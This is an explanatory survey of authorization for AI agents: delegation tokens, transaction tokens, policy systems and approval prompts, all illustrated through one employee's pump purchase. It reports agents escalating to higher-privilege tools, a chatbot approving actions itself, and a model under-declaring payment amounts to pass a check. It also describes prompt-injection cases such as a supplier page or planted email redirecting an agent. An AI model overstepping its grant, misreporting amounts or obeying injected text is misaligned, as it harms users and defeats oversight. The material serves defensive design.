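Under the standard, a service that applies access control must consider only the top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors, listed in the nested field, are "informational only". The payment service can refuse the order because helper-2 or Dana isn't allowed to make payments. It can use purchasing-agent's name only for its records, so it can't refuse the order for having come through that agent, even if the company has just discovered that the agent follows instructions from web pages.

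Even as a record, the nested field can be wrong. The authorisation server has to validate the subject token and the actor token, but the standard doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same task. A compromised helper could combine Dana's token from the pump purchase with another program's token from an unrelated job, and the server might then sign a history of a delegation that never took place. An optional field, "may_act", can specify which program may act for Dana, but not for which task.

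The standard also doesn't keep the old and new tokens linked. If Dana's original token changes or the company withdraws it, the helper's token may remain valid until it expires. Some products withdraw the helper's token when the original is withdrawn, but the standard doesn't require this.

*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) uses token exchange in front of a company's MCP servers, with each delegation adding one level of nesting. It describes the result as a complete and cryptographically bound trail. Altering the trail would invalidate its signature, but only the authorisation server signs the trail, not the agents named in it, so the signature shows what the server recorded.

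### A delegation that the user signs

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that the user sign the delegation herself. Their design extends OpenID Connect, the addition to OAuth that many websites use for logging in, and joins three tokens:

| Token | Who issues it | What it would contain for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | Identity provider | Dana's identity, as in an ordinary login |
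| Agent ID token | Identity provider, after Dana registers the agent | The agent's identifier, and optionally its abilities and limitations |
| Delegation token | Dana | References to the other two tokens, her limits, an expiry time and her signature |

The references can be hashes, so an attacker can't attach Dana's delegation to a different agent without causing a detectable mismatch. The payment service checks all three tokens and compares the order with Dana's limits. The service needs to trust the identity provider, but it doesn't have to be part of Dana's company. Dana needs a signing key and software that clearly shows what she is signing.

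A service can also use the agent ID token to find out what the agent can't do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal as if it were the doctor. The agent can process only text, so it ignores a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard caveat. If the agent's credentials had included this limitation, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

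Their tokens could travel inside verifiable credentials, a format that lets the holder disclose only the details a service needs. A supplier might then learn that an authorised buyer sent the agent without learning Dana's name. But OpenID Connect has better-established tools for renewing and withdrawing tokens, and South and colleagues expect combinations of the two to be most practical.

The delegation token links one user to one agent. If that agent delegates work to a helper, the helper needs its own credential, and the payment service needs a way to link that credential to Dana's.

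### Losing Dana or her limits along the way

Between Dana and the payment service, ordinary design choices can remove a name or a limit:

| Step | What happens | What the payment service can no longer establish |
|---|---|---|
| Dana to agent | Dana gives the agent her password | That an agent is acting |
| Dana to agent | Dana consents to "payments:create" and types the limit into the prompt | The 200-euro limit |
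| Agent to helper | The agent gives the helper a copy of its own token | That a helper is acting |
| Agent to helper | The helper exchanges Dana's token without an actor token | That any program is acting for her |
| Helper to payment service | The helper uses a purchasing tool that pays through its own account | That the order comes from Dana |

The purchasing tool in the last row may be following the rules. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) prohibits an MCP server from forwarding a client's token to another service. The server must use a separate token issued by the other service's authorisation server. According to Model Context Protocol's guidance, if the tool forwarded the client's token, the payment service's logs could show the request as coming from the wrong program, clients could get around the tool's own checks, and a thief could use the tool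 to exploit a stolen token.

These are good reasons for the prohibition, but the specification doesn't require the second token to identify Dana. If the tool uses one account for all its customers, the payment service can identify only the tool. The tool's operator could keep a record connecting the payment to Dana, which an auditor could use afterwards, but the payment service can't use that record to decide whether to pay.

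Her limits can also be lost when the tool uses its own account with the payment service. The helper's token may set a limit of 200 euros, and the tool may check this correctly. But if the tool's account allows payments of 10,000 euros, a fault in the tool can turn a 180-euro order into a much larger one, and the payment service cannot detect the error.

### Transaction tokens

One remedy is to fix the details of an operation when it enters a company's systems. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, describe a short-lived signed token for this purpose. Suppose a helper sends its order to the gateway in front of the company's purchasing system:

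1. The gateway checks the helper's access token and sends it to the company's transaction token service, along with the details of the order.
2. The service issues a token that names Dana and the gateway that requested it, and contains details such as "buy", "one pump" and "at most 200 euros".
3. The gateway sends this token to the first internal program, which might check the budget.
4. Each program verifies the token and forwards it unchanged to the next, until the order reaches the program that pays.

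The draft's own example is an order for 100 Microsoft shares. If an attacker controls the budget program and changes "one pump" to "ten pumps", the signature no longer matches, and the payment program rejects the token. The attacker also can't start a payment without a token from a real order.

An attacker who steals a token can reuse it until it expires, so the draft calls for lifetimes of minutes or less. Each token also has a transaction number, which the payment program can record so that it refuses a second order with the same number. This may fail if the company runs several copies of the program that don't share their records. A transaction token may also outlast the access token it came from, so if Dana's permission ends at 17:00, an order that entered the system at 16:59 might still go through shortly after that time.

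NIST describes transaction tokens as a way to carry authorisation through chains of people and agents while narrowing it at each delegation. In the basic design, however, the token service can narrow the permission only when it creates the token, and every program after that receives the same token. The draft also confines each token to a single trust domain, a group of systems under common security policies, so an outside supplier or payment firm must not accept it.

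The standard fields don't distinguish an agent from other software. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension that would. In the IETF's April 2026 version, an "actor" field identifies the agent, and a "principal" field identifies the person or system that set it to work. An agent operating independently could leave out the principal field. A payment service would then have to decide whether to accept an order that names no principal.

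### Signed chains and relational checks

Another remedy is for each participant to sign its own delegation, as in UCAN. The payment service then has signed evidence for each step of "Helper for (Agent for Dana)", the compound principal from the 1993 logic. A dishonest authorisation server couldn't forge the agent's delegation, because it doesn't have the agent's key.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the existing token exchange standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain. Their draft defines six profiles for verifiable chains, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. Full disclosure helps an auditor, but it could also show a supplier which other firms' agents Dana's company uses.

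Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object to storing a delegation in tokens at all. A token's contents stay the same after the server issues it, and a chain of agents needs a series of them. They instead treat delegation as a relationship that the system checks at the time of each request. The relationships form a graph, and a service asks whether a valid path connects the requester to the resource:

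helper-2 → delegate of purchasing-agent → delegate of Dana → may pay from the purchasing account

Each link can have conditions. In one of their examples, an employee lets an agent read her mailbox only while it operates inside the company's network. Dana's link might require a time before 17:00 and an amount of at most 200 euros. When helper-2 orders a pump, the payment program sends the amount and time with its query, and the system checks every link. If Dana removes her link to the agent, the next check fails for the helper too, so nobody has to find and cancel its token.

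Ibrahim and Li add these relationships to a company's existing access rules without rewriting them. An agent then needs both a valid delegation and a user who has the underlying right. Their design builds on OpenFGA, an open-source system modelled on one that Google uses.

The criticism of tokens is strongest for long tasks, but if each token lasts only two minutes, the authorisation server can apply changed conditions when it issues the next one, so the information is never very old. A graph gives more current answers, but every service must be able to query it. Dana's company can arrange this for its own purchasing system, whereas an outside payment firm may not want its payments to depend on a customer's database.

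| Approach | Who vouches for the delegation | Where it works | How limits change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The authorisation server | Services that trust that server | The server issues a new token |
| Transaction token | The company's token service | One trust domain | They stay fixed for the transaction |
| Signed chain | Each person or agent that delegates | Services that can verify the signers' keys | Each signer can add limits |
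| Relational check | Whoever maintains the graph | Services that can query the graph | The next check uses the new conditions |

A company could combine several of these. Dana's company might keep delegations in a graph, check the graph before issuing a transaction token, and send a signed chain to outside suppliers.

### Current standards

MCP has the most direct influence on how agents connect to tools, but its authorisation rules are optional and apply to servers that agents reach over the web. A server that runs on Dana's own computer and communicates directly with the agent should instead get its credentials from its environment, often as an API key in a settings file.

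For web servers that follow the rules, clients must specify which server a token is for, and servers must reject tokens meant for other servers. The specification leaves the design of scopes to each service. It doesn't define a chain from a user through several agents, or require a token to identify the agent separately from the software that runs it.

It does let an agent ask for more access during a task. If the agent's token lacks a scope, the server replies with the missing scope, and the software requests a new token. The request should include the scopes the software asked for earlier, so that the agent doesn't lose access it still needs. As a result, permissions accumulate, and an agent that needed Dana's order history in the morning may still have access to it when paying for the pump in the afternoon.

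Tabata (2026) wrote *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* for the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol. Tabata counts six refinements in the July version and no fundamentally new concepts. Most of the refinements make it harder to confuse one authorisation server with another. Tabata sees the protocol's reliance on established OAuth practice as an advantage for companies that already use OAuth. But those companies also take on a limitation that Otsuka and colleagues identified in April: OAuth handles a single delegation well but lacks a way to connect several.

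An optional Model Context Protocol extension lets a company's identity provider decide centrally which MCP servers staff may use, so employees don't have to approve each server themselves. In a similar situation, the IETF draft *ID JWT Authz Grant* (May 2026) has the identity provider vouch for the user and broker the connection, while the other service's authorisation server decides what access to give.

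The IETF's work on delegation chains is at different stages. By June, its steering group had approved a standard for carrying identity and authorisation from one domain to another, which was awaiting publication, according to the IETF's *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026). The OAuth working group has reached consensus on transaction tokens, which it planned to submit to the steering group in December 2026.

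The drafts specifically about agents are less advanced. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it. Raut's proposal is an individual submission, and its May version was due to expire on 23 November. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for naming actors across several kinds of token, and the draft expires on 1 November. The June draft by Prasad and colleagues expires on 17 December. A company that adopts any of these now may have to change its software later, or find that its suppliers chose a different format.

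### What a valid chain can't show

Even if every token names Dana, the agent and the helper, and every signature is valid, the order may not be what Dana wanted. For example, text on a supplier's page might lead the agent to buy a 199-euro pump when the 120-euro model would have suited her. Zero-trust policies have the same limitation. A reader commenting on NIST's article made the objection more generally, saying that work can drift from what the user intended even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid.

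The first line in the 1993 logic is "Agent says (Dana says r)", a statement that an agent can send whether or not Dana wanted r. Her certificate proves that she appointed the agent, but the service has to trust the agent's claim that she wanted r. Abadi and colleagues allowed for the delegate to check that a request was reasonable before passing it on. If the delegate uses a language model, the model would make this check after being influenced by the supplier's page.

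Defenders of delegation credentials can reply that the chain still limits the loss, in this case to 79 euros. South and colleagues argue that permissions on resources constrain an agent even when someone has tricked it. The reply is strong as long as the service that enforces the limits receives them.

They can also reply that the chain establishes responsibility. The records show that Dana delegated the purchase and that a particular agent placed the order, so her employer can investigate the agent without accusing her of choosing the pump. The supplier can show why it accepted the order. But this evidence of who did what doesn't settle who should pay for the mistake. Otsuka and colleagues report that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents by April 2026.

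A more specific delegation would narrow the gap. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, SUDP, that ties the user's approval to a standardised description of the operation. If Dana approved "120 euros to this supplier for this model", the payment service could reject the 199-euro order. But she could give that approval only after the agent had found the pump, and a longer task might require dozens of approvals. To avoid asking her each time, the company needs to derive narrow enough permissions from the one sentence she typed at the start.

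## Turning a task into permissions

Dana's instruction to buy one pump for at most 200 euros from an approved supplier is more precise than most, but it leaves out much of what a system has to enforce, such as which files the agent may read while choosing, how long the permission lasts and whether helpers may use it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes recording these details in an authorisation envelope, which would list the permitted operations, objects and recipients, along with a time window and a limit on delegation. A request like "triage these tickets" contains none of this, so the model has to infer the operations from the goal.

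OAuth scopes don't fill the gap. In an example from *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a user asks an agent to transfer a quarter of her balance at one bank to another. The right amount depends on the balance at that moment, which no fixed scope can express. The paper proposes treating the task itself as the authorisation, so that services allow only the operations it implies and no permission remains afterwards. Someone or something still has to work out which operations those are. Existing systems do this in several ways:

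| Starting point | What derives the permissions | Possible result for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written in advance | A person | Stop any payment over 200 euros |
| The task and trusted data | A language model | Pay only accounts on the supplier list, up to 200 euros |
| The task and the scopes the agent requests | A language model | Grant "payments:create" and refuse "payroll:read" |
| The agent's plan | An optimisation program | Grant the narrowest scopes that cover every call in the plan |

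### Rules written by hand

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing rules. Each rule specifies an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and what to do if they all hold. Dana's price limit might look like this:

```
rule @pump_price
trigger Payment
check
    amount_over_200
enforce
    stop
end
```

The company needs a second rule for unapproved suppliers, because a rule applies only when all its conditions hold. A rule can also have the system ask the user, make the model re-examine its decision or run a different action. Checking the rules before each action takes milliseconds.

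In tests, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe runs by code-writing agents, all hazardous actions in a set of robot tasks, and every traffic violation in a set of driving scenarios. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. Its rules for robots had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so they raised few false alarms but missed about 29% of the hazards.

Someone has to write code to compute a condition like "amount_over_200", and a rule can't use information that this code can't access. Any action that no rule covers goes ahead, so if nobody wrote a rule about payroll files, Dana's agent can open them while looking for a cost code. A rule with a fixed limit on price also needs rewriting when the next pump costs 250 euros.

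### Policies derived from trusted context

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, generate a new policy for each task. Their system, Conseca, works in three steps:

1. A language model receives the user's request, documentation for the tools, and trusted context, which is data that the developer believes attackers can't influence.
2. The model writes a policy. For each operation, the policy states whether the agent may use it, which arguments are acceptable and why.
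3. Ordinary code compares each of the agent's actions with the policy. It refuses anything the policy doesn't allow and tells the agent the reason.

The model that writes the policy doesn't read web pages or the contents of emails, so an instruction on a supplier's page can't change the policy. If the company includes its supplier list in the trusted context, the policy can restrict payments to the accounts on that list.

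Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype on 20 file and email tasks, with five trials each. They also planted an email with instructions for the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee.

| Policy | Tasks completed, on average | Blocked inappropriate forwarding? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 | No |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 of 20 | No |
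| Fixed, allows no changes | 0.0 of 20 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 of 20 | Yes |

Without a policy, the agent forwarded messages even when its task was only to categorise emails. Conseca allowed forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The result is promising, but the test was small and the researchers wrote the tasks themselves.

Conseca has difficulty when the necessary actions depend on untrusted data. If Dana asks her agent to do whatever her manager's latest email requests, the policy model can't predict which operations to allow without reading the email. Conseca can also block harmless steps that a task doesn't strictly require, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, which sometimes left the test agent stuck.

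A policy can also fail to match its explanation. In the published example, the explanation limits recipients to people on the user's work email list, but the constraint accepts any address containing "@work.com", which would include an attacker's address at work.com.example.net. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on expert reviewers to catch such mismatches.

### Scopes matched to the task

An OAuth authorisation server normally receives the agent's list of requested scopes but not the task. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a trusted proxy records the user's request and forwards it to both the server and the agent. When the agent requests access to a tool, a language model on the server judges whether the task calls for that tool. The server then issues a token that covers only the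 tools the model approved.

The researchers generated 1,056 tasks for each number of tools from one to three, using tools from 12 public MCP servers. They then mixed correct tool requests with incorrect ones. GPT-4o made the decisions, with these results on the test set:

| Tools the task needs | Decisions that were correct | Needed tools that the model approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% |
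| 3 | 72% | 57% |

An agent usually needs all of its tools to finish a task. If the model approves each needed tool with an independent probability of 0.57, it approves all three in 0.57³ ≈ 19% of three-tool tasks, a false-negative rate of about 0.81. El Helou and colleagues report a similar rate of 0.78 for the combined decisions. The model did better on a public dataset whose three-tool tasks state each action explicitly, approving 86% of the needed tools.

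Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, but making them stricter or more lenient may not be enough. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models left out permissions that a task needed and granted sensitive ones that it didn't. Even granting exactly the scopes a task needs has limited value if they are as broad as "payments:create".

### Permissions fitted to a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculate the permissions without a language model. The agent submits a plan of its tool calls, and MiniScope uses each service's public documentation to find out which scopes permit each call. It then solves an optimisation problem, where xᵥ is 1 if it selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't:

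minimise Σ cost(v) · xᵥ, with at least one selected scope permitting each call in the plan

MiniScope selects the scopes that cover a task while permitting the fewest operations in total. Suppose Dana's agent plans to read the supplier list and make a payment. If "suppliers:read" permits three operations, "payments:create" permits two and "purchasing:all" permits 20, MiniScope selects the two narrow scopes, which together permit five. It prompts Dana to approve any scope she hasn't already granted, and a separate component checks every call against the granted scopes.

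This procedure can expose an attack that changes the agent's plan. In one example, a user asks an agent to reply to an email, and the agent gets read-only access to find it. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. When the agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope must ask the user for permission to delete messages, and the user can refuse.

Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope with language models that chose scopes for the same plans, across ten services including Gmail and Slack. Three proprietary models found the optimal scopes in 70–83% of cases, and two open models in 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. The researchers also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that permitted 50 operations, but scopes permitting 32 would have been enough.

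MiniScope can't stop an attack that stays within a granted scope. A payment to the wrong account uses the same tool call as a payment to the supplier. Counting operations is also a crude measure of risk. Suppose one scope lets the agent read and delete invoices, and another lets it read invoices and three other kinds of record. For a plan that only reads invoices, MiniScope would select the scope that permits deletion, because it covers two operations instead of four. A company can assign its own weights, but it may have no obvious way to rank the options. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether its best solution is unique. If several sets of permissions would work, the person approving the request should see the alternatives.

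### Choosing the plan

MiniScope minimises the permissions for the plan it receives, even if a less intrusive plan would achieve the same goal. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege begins with the choice of plan. They express this as a condition:

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

Here g is the goal and Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve it with at least quality q. A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs, and G is the set of permissions currently granted. Suppose Dana's grant lets the agent read the supplier list and her machine's maintenance record, browse approved shops, and pay an approved supplier up to 200 euros. The agent could buy the pump in two ways:

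| Step | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the right model | Read the maintenance record | Search Dana's mailbox for the last order |
| Compare prices | Visit the approved shops | Send the old order to an outside comparison service |
| Buy | Pay an approved supplier 180 euros | Pay an approved supplier 180 euros |
| Permissions missing from G | None | Reading the mailbox, sending company data to the service |

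If both plans find the right pump, both belong to Π_q(g), but only plan 1 satisfies A(π) ⊆ G. If the agent submitted only plan 2, MiniScope would correctly report that the plan needs mailbox access. Dana might then conclude that buying a pump requires mailbox access.

The maintenance record might not include the model number. Plan 1 could then lead to the wrong pump and would no longer meet the quality threshold. The agent could ask Dana for the number, request permission to find that one order in her mailbox, or offer her a shortlist instead of buying anything. It can't determine which of these it needs until it has read the record. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first and requiring separate approval for any access beyond that grant.

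Even technically sophisticated users have long struggled to tell whether software could work with less access, so developers have little incentive to reduce it. *Apples and Oranges* (2015) gives the example of a tool for translating web pages, which developers could build to need far less privilege while serving many users equally well. For agents, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes representing privilege during planning, so that the agent can consider it before choosing its tools.

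### How agents choose when nothing stops them

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents choose lower-privilege tools on their own. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated tasks, each with three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools. Two language models and human reviewers checked that every tool could complete its task alone. The researchers then made lower-privilege tools return temporary errors, such as a failed connection, and gave the agent up to five turns.

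Six of the 11 models used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of tasks while a suitable lower-privilege one remained untried. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in five tasks, after one lower-privilege tool failed in 13, and after two failed in 35. A connection error doesn't justify seeking more access, and after two failures the agent could reasonably have switched to the third lower-privilege tool.

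In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on eight models. Including each tool's privilege in its description reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format didn't help. On most models, though, the agents mainly tried the standard tools first and escalated to higher-privilege ones later. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best configuration, agents completed 51.1% of tasks without a higher-privilege tool, up from 18.8%.

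Later models may overstep less often, but their permissions still need to be enforced. An agent that went beyond its grant in 3% of tasks, for example, would do so about 30 times in every 1,000. It may overstep less often in ordinary tasks than in a test, but an attacker can look for the conditions that make it overstep most. The measured rate also applies to only one version of one model, so it may change when a company installs another. The payroll server can refuse an agent that has no credential for it, whichever model the agent runs on.

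### What an approval covers

A person can also grant a missing permission by approving a request. Zhou and Zhang recommend that the request describe the additional access the agent would receive and any less intrusive alternative. If Dana's agent proposes plan 2, she should learn that it would search her mailbox and that the maintenance record might be enough.

Her approval should apply only to the proposal she saw. Suppose she approves an order for 180 euros, the connection fails, and the agent tries again with a different pump for 195 euros. If the software recorded only that she had approved the payment step, the new order would go through. *Janus* (2026), which describes a system for recording and checking agents' actions, reports a similar error. Its audit had confirmed every decision as correct because it checked each one separately. *Janus* concludes that an approval must be tied to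 the proposal, not to the attempt.

The approval screen should also take its details from the order itself. In tests of the same system, an automatic check blocked every payment that a model declared to be over the limit, but seven payments went through after the model declared less than the amount requested.

Several tool calls may carry out one decision, so Dana shouldn't have to approve each of them. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions remain valid. An "always allow" button can permit far more than the user intended. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a user who lets an agent search a sales project's folder without asking. The same permission also lets the agent search the user's home directory, and it remains after the task ends. The paper's system, Conleash, reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its arguments. With such limits, Dana's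 approval could cover another attempt to buy the same pump from the same supplier at the same price, but not a different order.

### How often to ask

The Australian Signals Directorate's advice supports having a person approve each consequential act. That person may notice problems that no rule anticipated, such as a pump that won't fit the machine. One objection is that frequent prompts turn approval into a habit. Research on other software has found that people who receive too many prompts often grant too much.

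In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended either to ask for approval constantly or to let a model decide with little user control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission policy, and users could not approve actions in advance. In its agent mode, users could not set permissions for the remote browser it controls. Claude's chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but the chatbot sometimes approved actions itself, including creating an email draft.

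Withdrawing permission was often difficult too. Once a user had given Claude Cowork access to a folder, Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke it within the app, and old sessions kept their permissions when reopened. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. These products change quickly, so some details may already be out of date.

Grouping permissions can reduce the number of prompts. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests. MiniScope prompted for confirmation on 18–60% of them, depending on the simulated user's attitude to risk. When a language model simulated the user, MiniScope prompted a quarter as often as a system that required a decision on each operation. The simulation couldn't show whether real people would read the prompts.

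A system can also predict what the user would decide. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked participants to make data-sharing decisions for a fictional personal assistant, in areas such as health and finance. They built a system that predicts later decisions from the context and the user's earlier choices. They conclude that prediction can substantially reduce the number of questions, but that the system should still ask when its confidence is low and let users revoke permissions. Even if the system correctly predicts that Dana would share her mailbox, she hasn't agreed to share it unless she has authorised the system to decide for her.

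Users can instead write standing rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. The study compared approval of each action, automated review by a model, and rules that participants wrote to allow, deny or ask about whole categories of consequences. The participants' rules blocked less overreach than either of the other methods, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026).

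One possible reason is that people write these rules before they know which actions will come up. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), unrelated to the recording system of the same name, presents software for comparing permission designs. The software includes an assistant that turns one decision into a broader rule. Tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. Brigham and colleagues conclude that "no single design is best for all contexts".

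Yan's result supports asking about individual actions, but one simulated day is probably too short to show what happens after months of prompts. If buying the pump takes 300 tool calls and Dana has to approve them all, she could easily miss a wrong account number in one of them. If the software asks only about the payment and access outside her grant, she may have one or two requests to read, and the company would rely on enforced rules for everything else.

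This arrangement requires software that can recognise a consequential act. A payment is easy to identify because it goes through a payment tool. A message in the supplier's contact form is harder to classify because the tool call is the same whether the message contains a delivery address or the contents of Dana's mailbox.

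## Checking actions and the data behind them

When Dana's agent pays for a pump, its request passes through several pieces of software before any money moves. The company can check the request at any of them, but each has different information about the payment.

### Where to put the check

The software that runs the agent can first check an action at the tool call. It receives the tool's name and arguments, such as an amount and an account number, and can compare them with a rule before running the tool. The call doesn't show what the tool will do internally.

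Agents that work through a web browser click, scroll and type instead of calling a payment tool, and it is hard to tell from a click's position on the screen what the click will do. *ceLLMate* (2025) therefore intercepts the HTTP requests that the browser sends to websites. These requests carry out the purchases and changes, so a rule can refer to them, but somebody has to work out which requests make a purchase on each site.

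The operating system controls files, processes and network connections, whichever tool uses them. It can stop a faulty tool from opening the payroll files, but it can't easily distinguish two encrypted payments to the same service. The payment service has the actual account and amount, and nobody can pay without going through it. However, its only information about Dana's task is what the order and credential contain.

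| Unwanted action | Tool call | Browser request | Operating system | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent calls the payment tool with an unapproved account | Can stop it | Not involved | Can't stop it | Can stop it if it has the supplier list |
| The agent clicks "pay" on a web page with an unapproved account | Can't stop it | Can stop it | Can't stop it | Can stop it if it has the supplier list |
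| A tool opens payroll files while it runs | Can't stop it | Not involved | Can stop it | Not involved |

### Offering a tool and authorising each use

Developers often build agents with frameworks, libraries that supply the agent loop and connect it to tools. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether a particular call, with the values the model supplied, is authorised.

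LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the requested tool by name and run it with the model's arguments. Checking the format of those arguments can't distinguish an attacker's account number from a supplier's, because both have the same format. Stripe's toolkit can restrict the available actions and use a key with limited permissions. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and other payment details that the model provides.

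These findings concern the default settings of particular versions, and developers can add their own checks. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't present the findings as software vulnerabilities. He didn't audit Stripe's remote server, which may perform more checks.

He proposes a component called ScopeGate, which sits between the model and the tools. For Dana's payment, its five checks would work like this:

1. Scope: the policy must list the payment tool.
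2. Authorisation: the payee's account must be on the approved list.
3. Money ceiling: the amount must be a finite number from 0 to 200.
4. Idempotency: the order must have a key that identifies this purchase, so that the payment service can recognise a repeated request.
5. Default deny: ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error.

In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain's default path changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. ScopeGate refused the identical call. It also refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that was told why each call was refused and could adapt. In a separate test, it allowed all 10 harmless calls. An earlier version of ScopeGate accepted "not a number", a special value for undefined results, as an amount, because a simple comparison never ranks that value above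 the ceiling. The tests are small and Mellafe Zuvic designed them himself, so they mainly show that the missing check is easy to add.

ScopeGate's policy has to come from outside the model. If the agent could add accounts to the supplier list, text on a web page could lead it to add an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic applies this requirement strictly and rules out even policies that a model helped to write in advance. That would exclude many systems that derive permissions from a task.

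### Progent's rules for the pump

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a model write the policy but restrict how it can change. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on the arguments. In simplified form, a rule for the pump could be:

```
allow pay
when { payee in approved_accounts, amount <= 200 }
fallback return "Payment refused. Try an approved supplier."
```

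The fallback determines whether Progent responds to a refusal by stopping the agent, asking the user, or returning a message so that the agent can try something else. Rules that forbid calls take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Unlike AgentSpec, it would therefore keep Dana's agent out of the payroll files without a specific rule about them.

A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ the proposed policy. Progent applies the change automatically only if

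A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, makes this comparison without a language model. Suppose the agent finds a suitable pump for 180 euros. The policy model can narrow the rule to that supplier's account and that price without approval. If a supplier's page leads the model to add a new account, the solver finds a payment that P′ allows and P doesn't, so the change needs approval. In tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

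A malicious page could still influence a change that only removes permissions. For example, an approved supplier might get the model to drop its competitors' accounts from the rule. The solver would accept this because the new policy allows fewer payments.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that writing these by hand is error-prone. Progent also doesn't address attacks on the text that an agent shows its user.

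### How a correct policy gets lost

A policy can be correct when the user approves it and still fail to restrict the agent. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records the permitted content and recipient correctly, but issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service checks this credential and finds it valid, so the agent can send any message to anyone.

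Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a condition:

α(𝓔(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

The terms have the following meanings:

- P is the policy that the user approved.
- M(P) is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that implement it.
- 𝓔(M(P)) is everything those controls allow to happen, whether or not the agent tries it.
- α translates these effects into the policy's terms, for example from a transfer to a particular account number into "pay an approved supplier".
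- ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the approved policy permits.

Suppose M(P) consists only of a credential with the scope "payments:create". Then 𝓔(M(P)) includes a payment of 900 euros to a stranger, which is outside ⟦P⟧, so the condition fails even if Dana's agent only ever tries to buy the right pump and succeeds. The Progent rule would block that payment if it were placed in front of the payment tool, as long as the agent can't use the credential some other way. Whether an order stays within a limit of one pump also depends on earlier orders, so for such limits both sides of the condition have to contain whole histories of actions.

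Controls that block everything also satisfy the condition, so meeting it doesn't show that the agent can still do its job. A program can check the condition if the policy and the tool descriptions use a sufficiently restricted logical language. The translation α must also err on the side of including too many effects, and the agent must have no way around the controls. If an update to the payment tool makes it forward orders to another firm, the company has to repeat the check, even though the tool's name and arguments haven't changed.

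### When an allowed call serves an attacker

Restricting payments to known accounts doesn't stop an attacker from choosing among them. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. In its simulated banking tasks, injected instructions still diverted payments to the user's existing payees. In a travel task, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request, and the written policy didn't forbid it.

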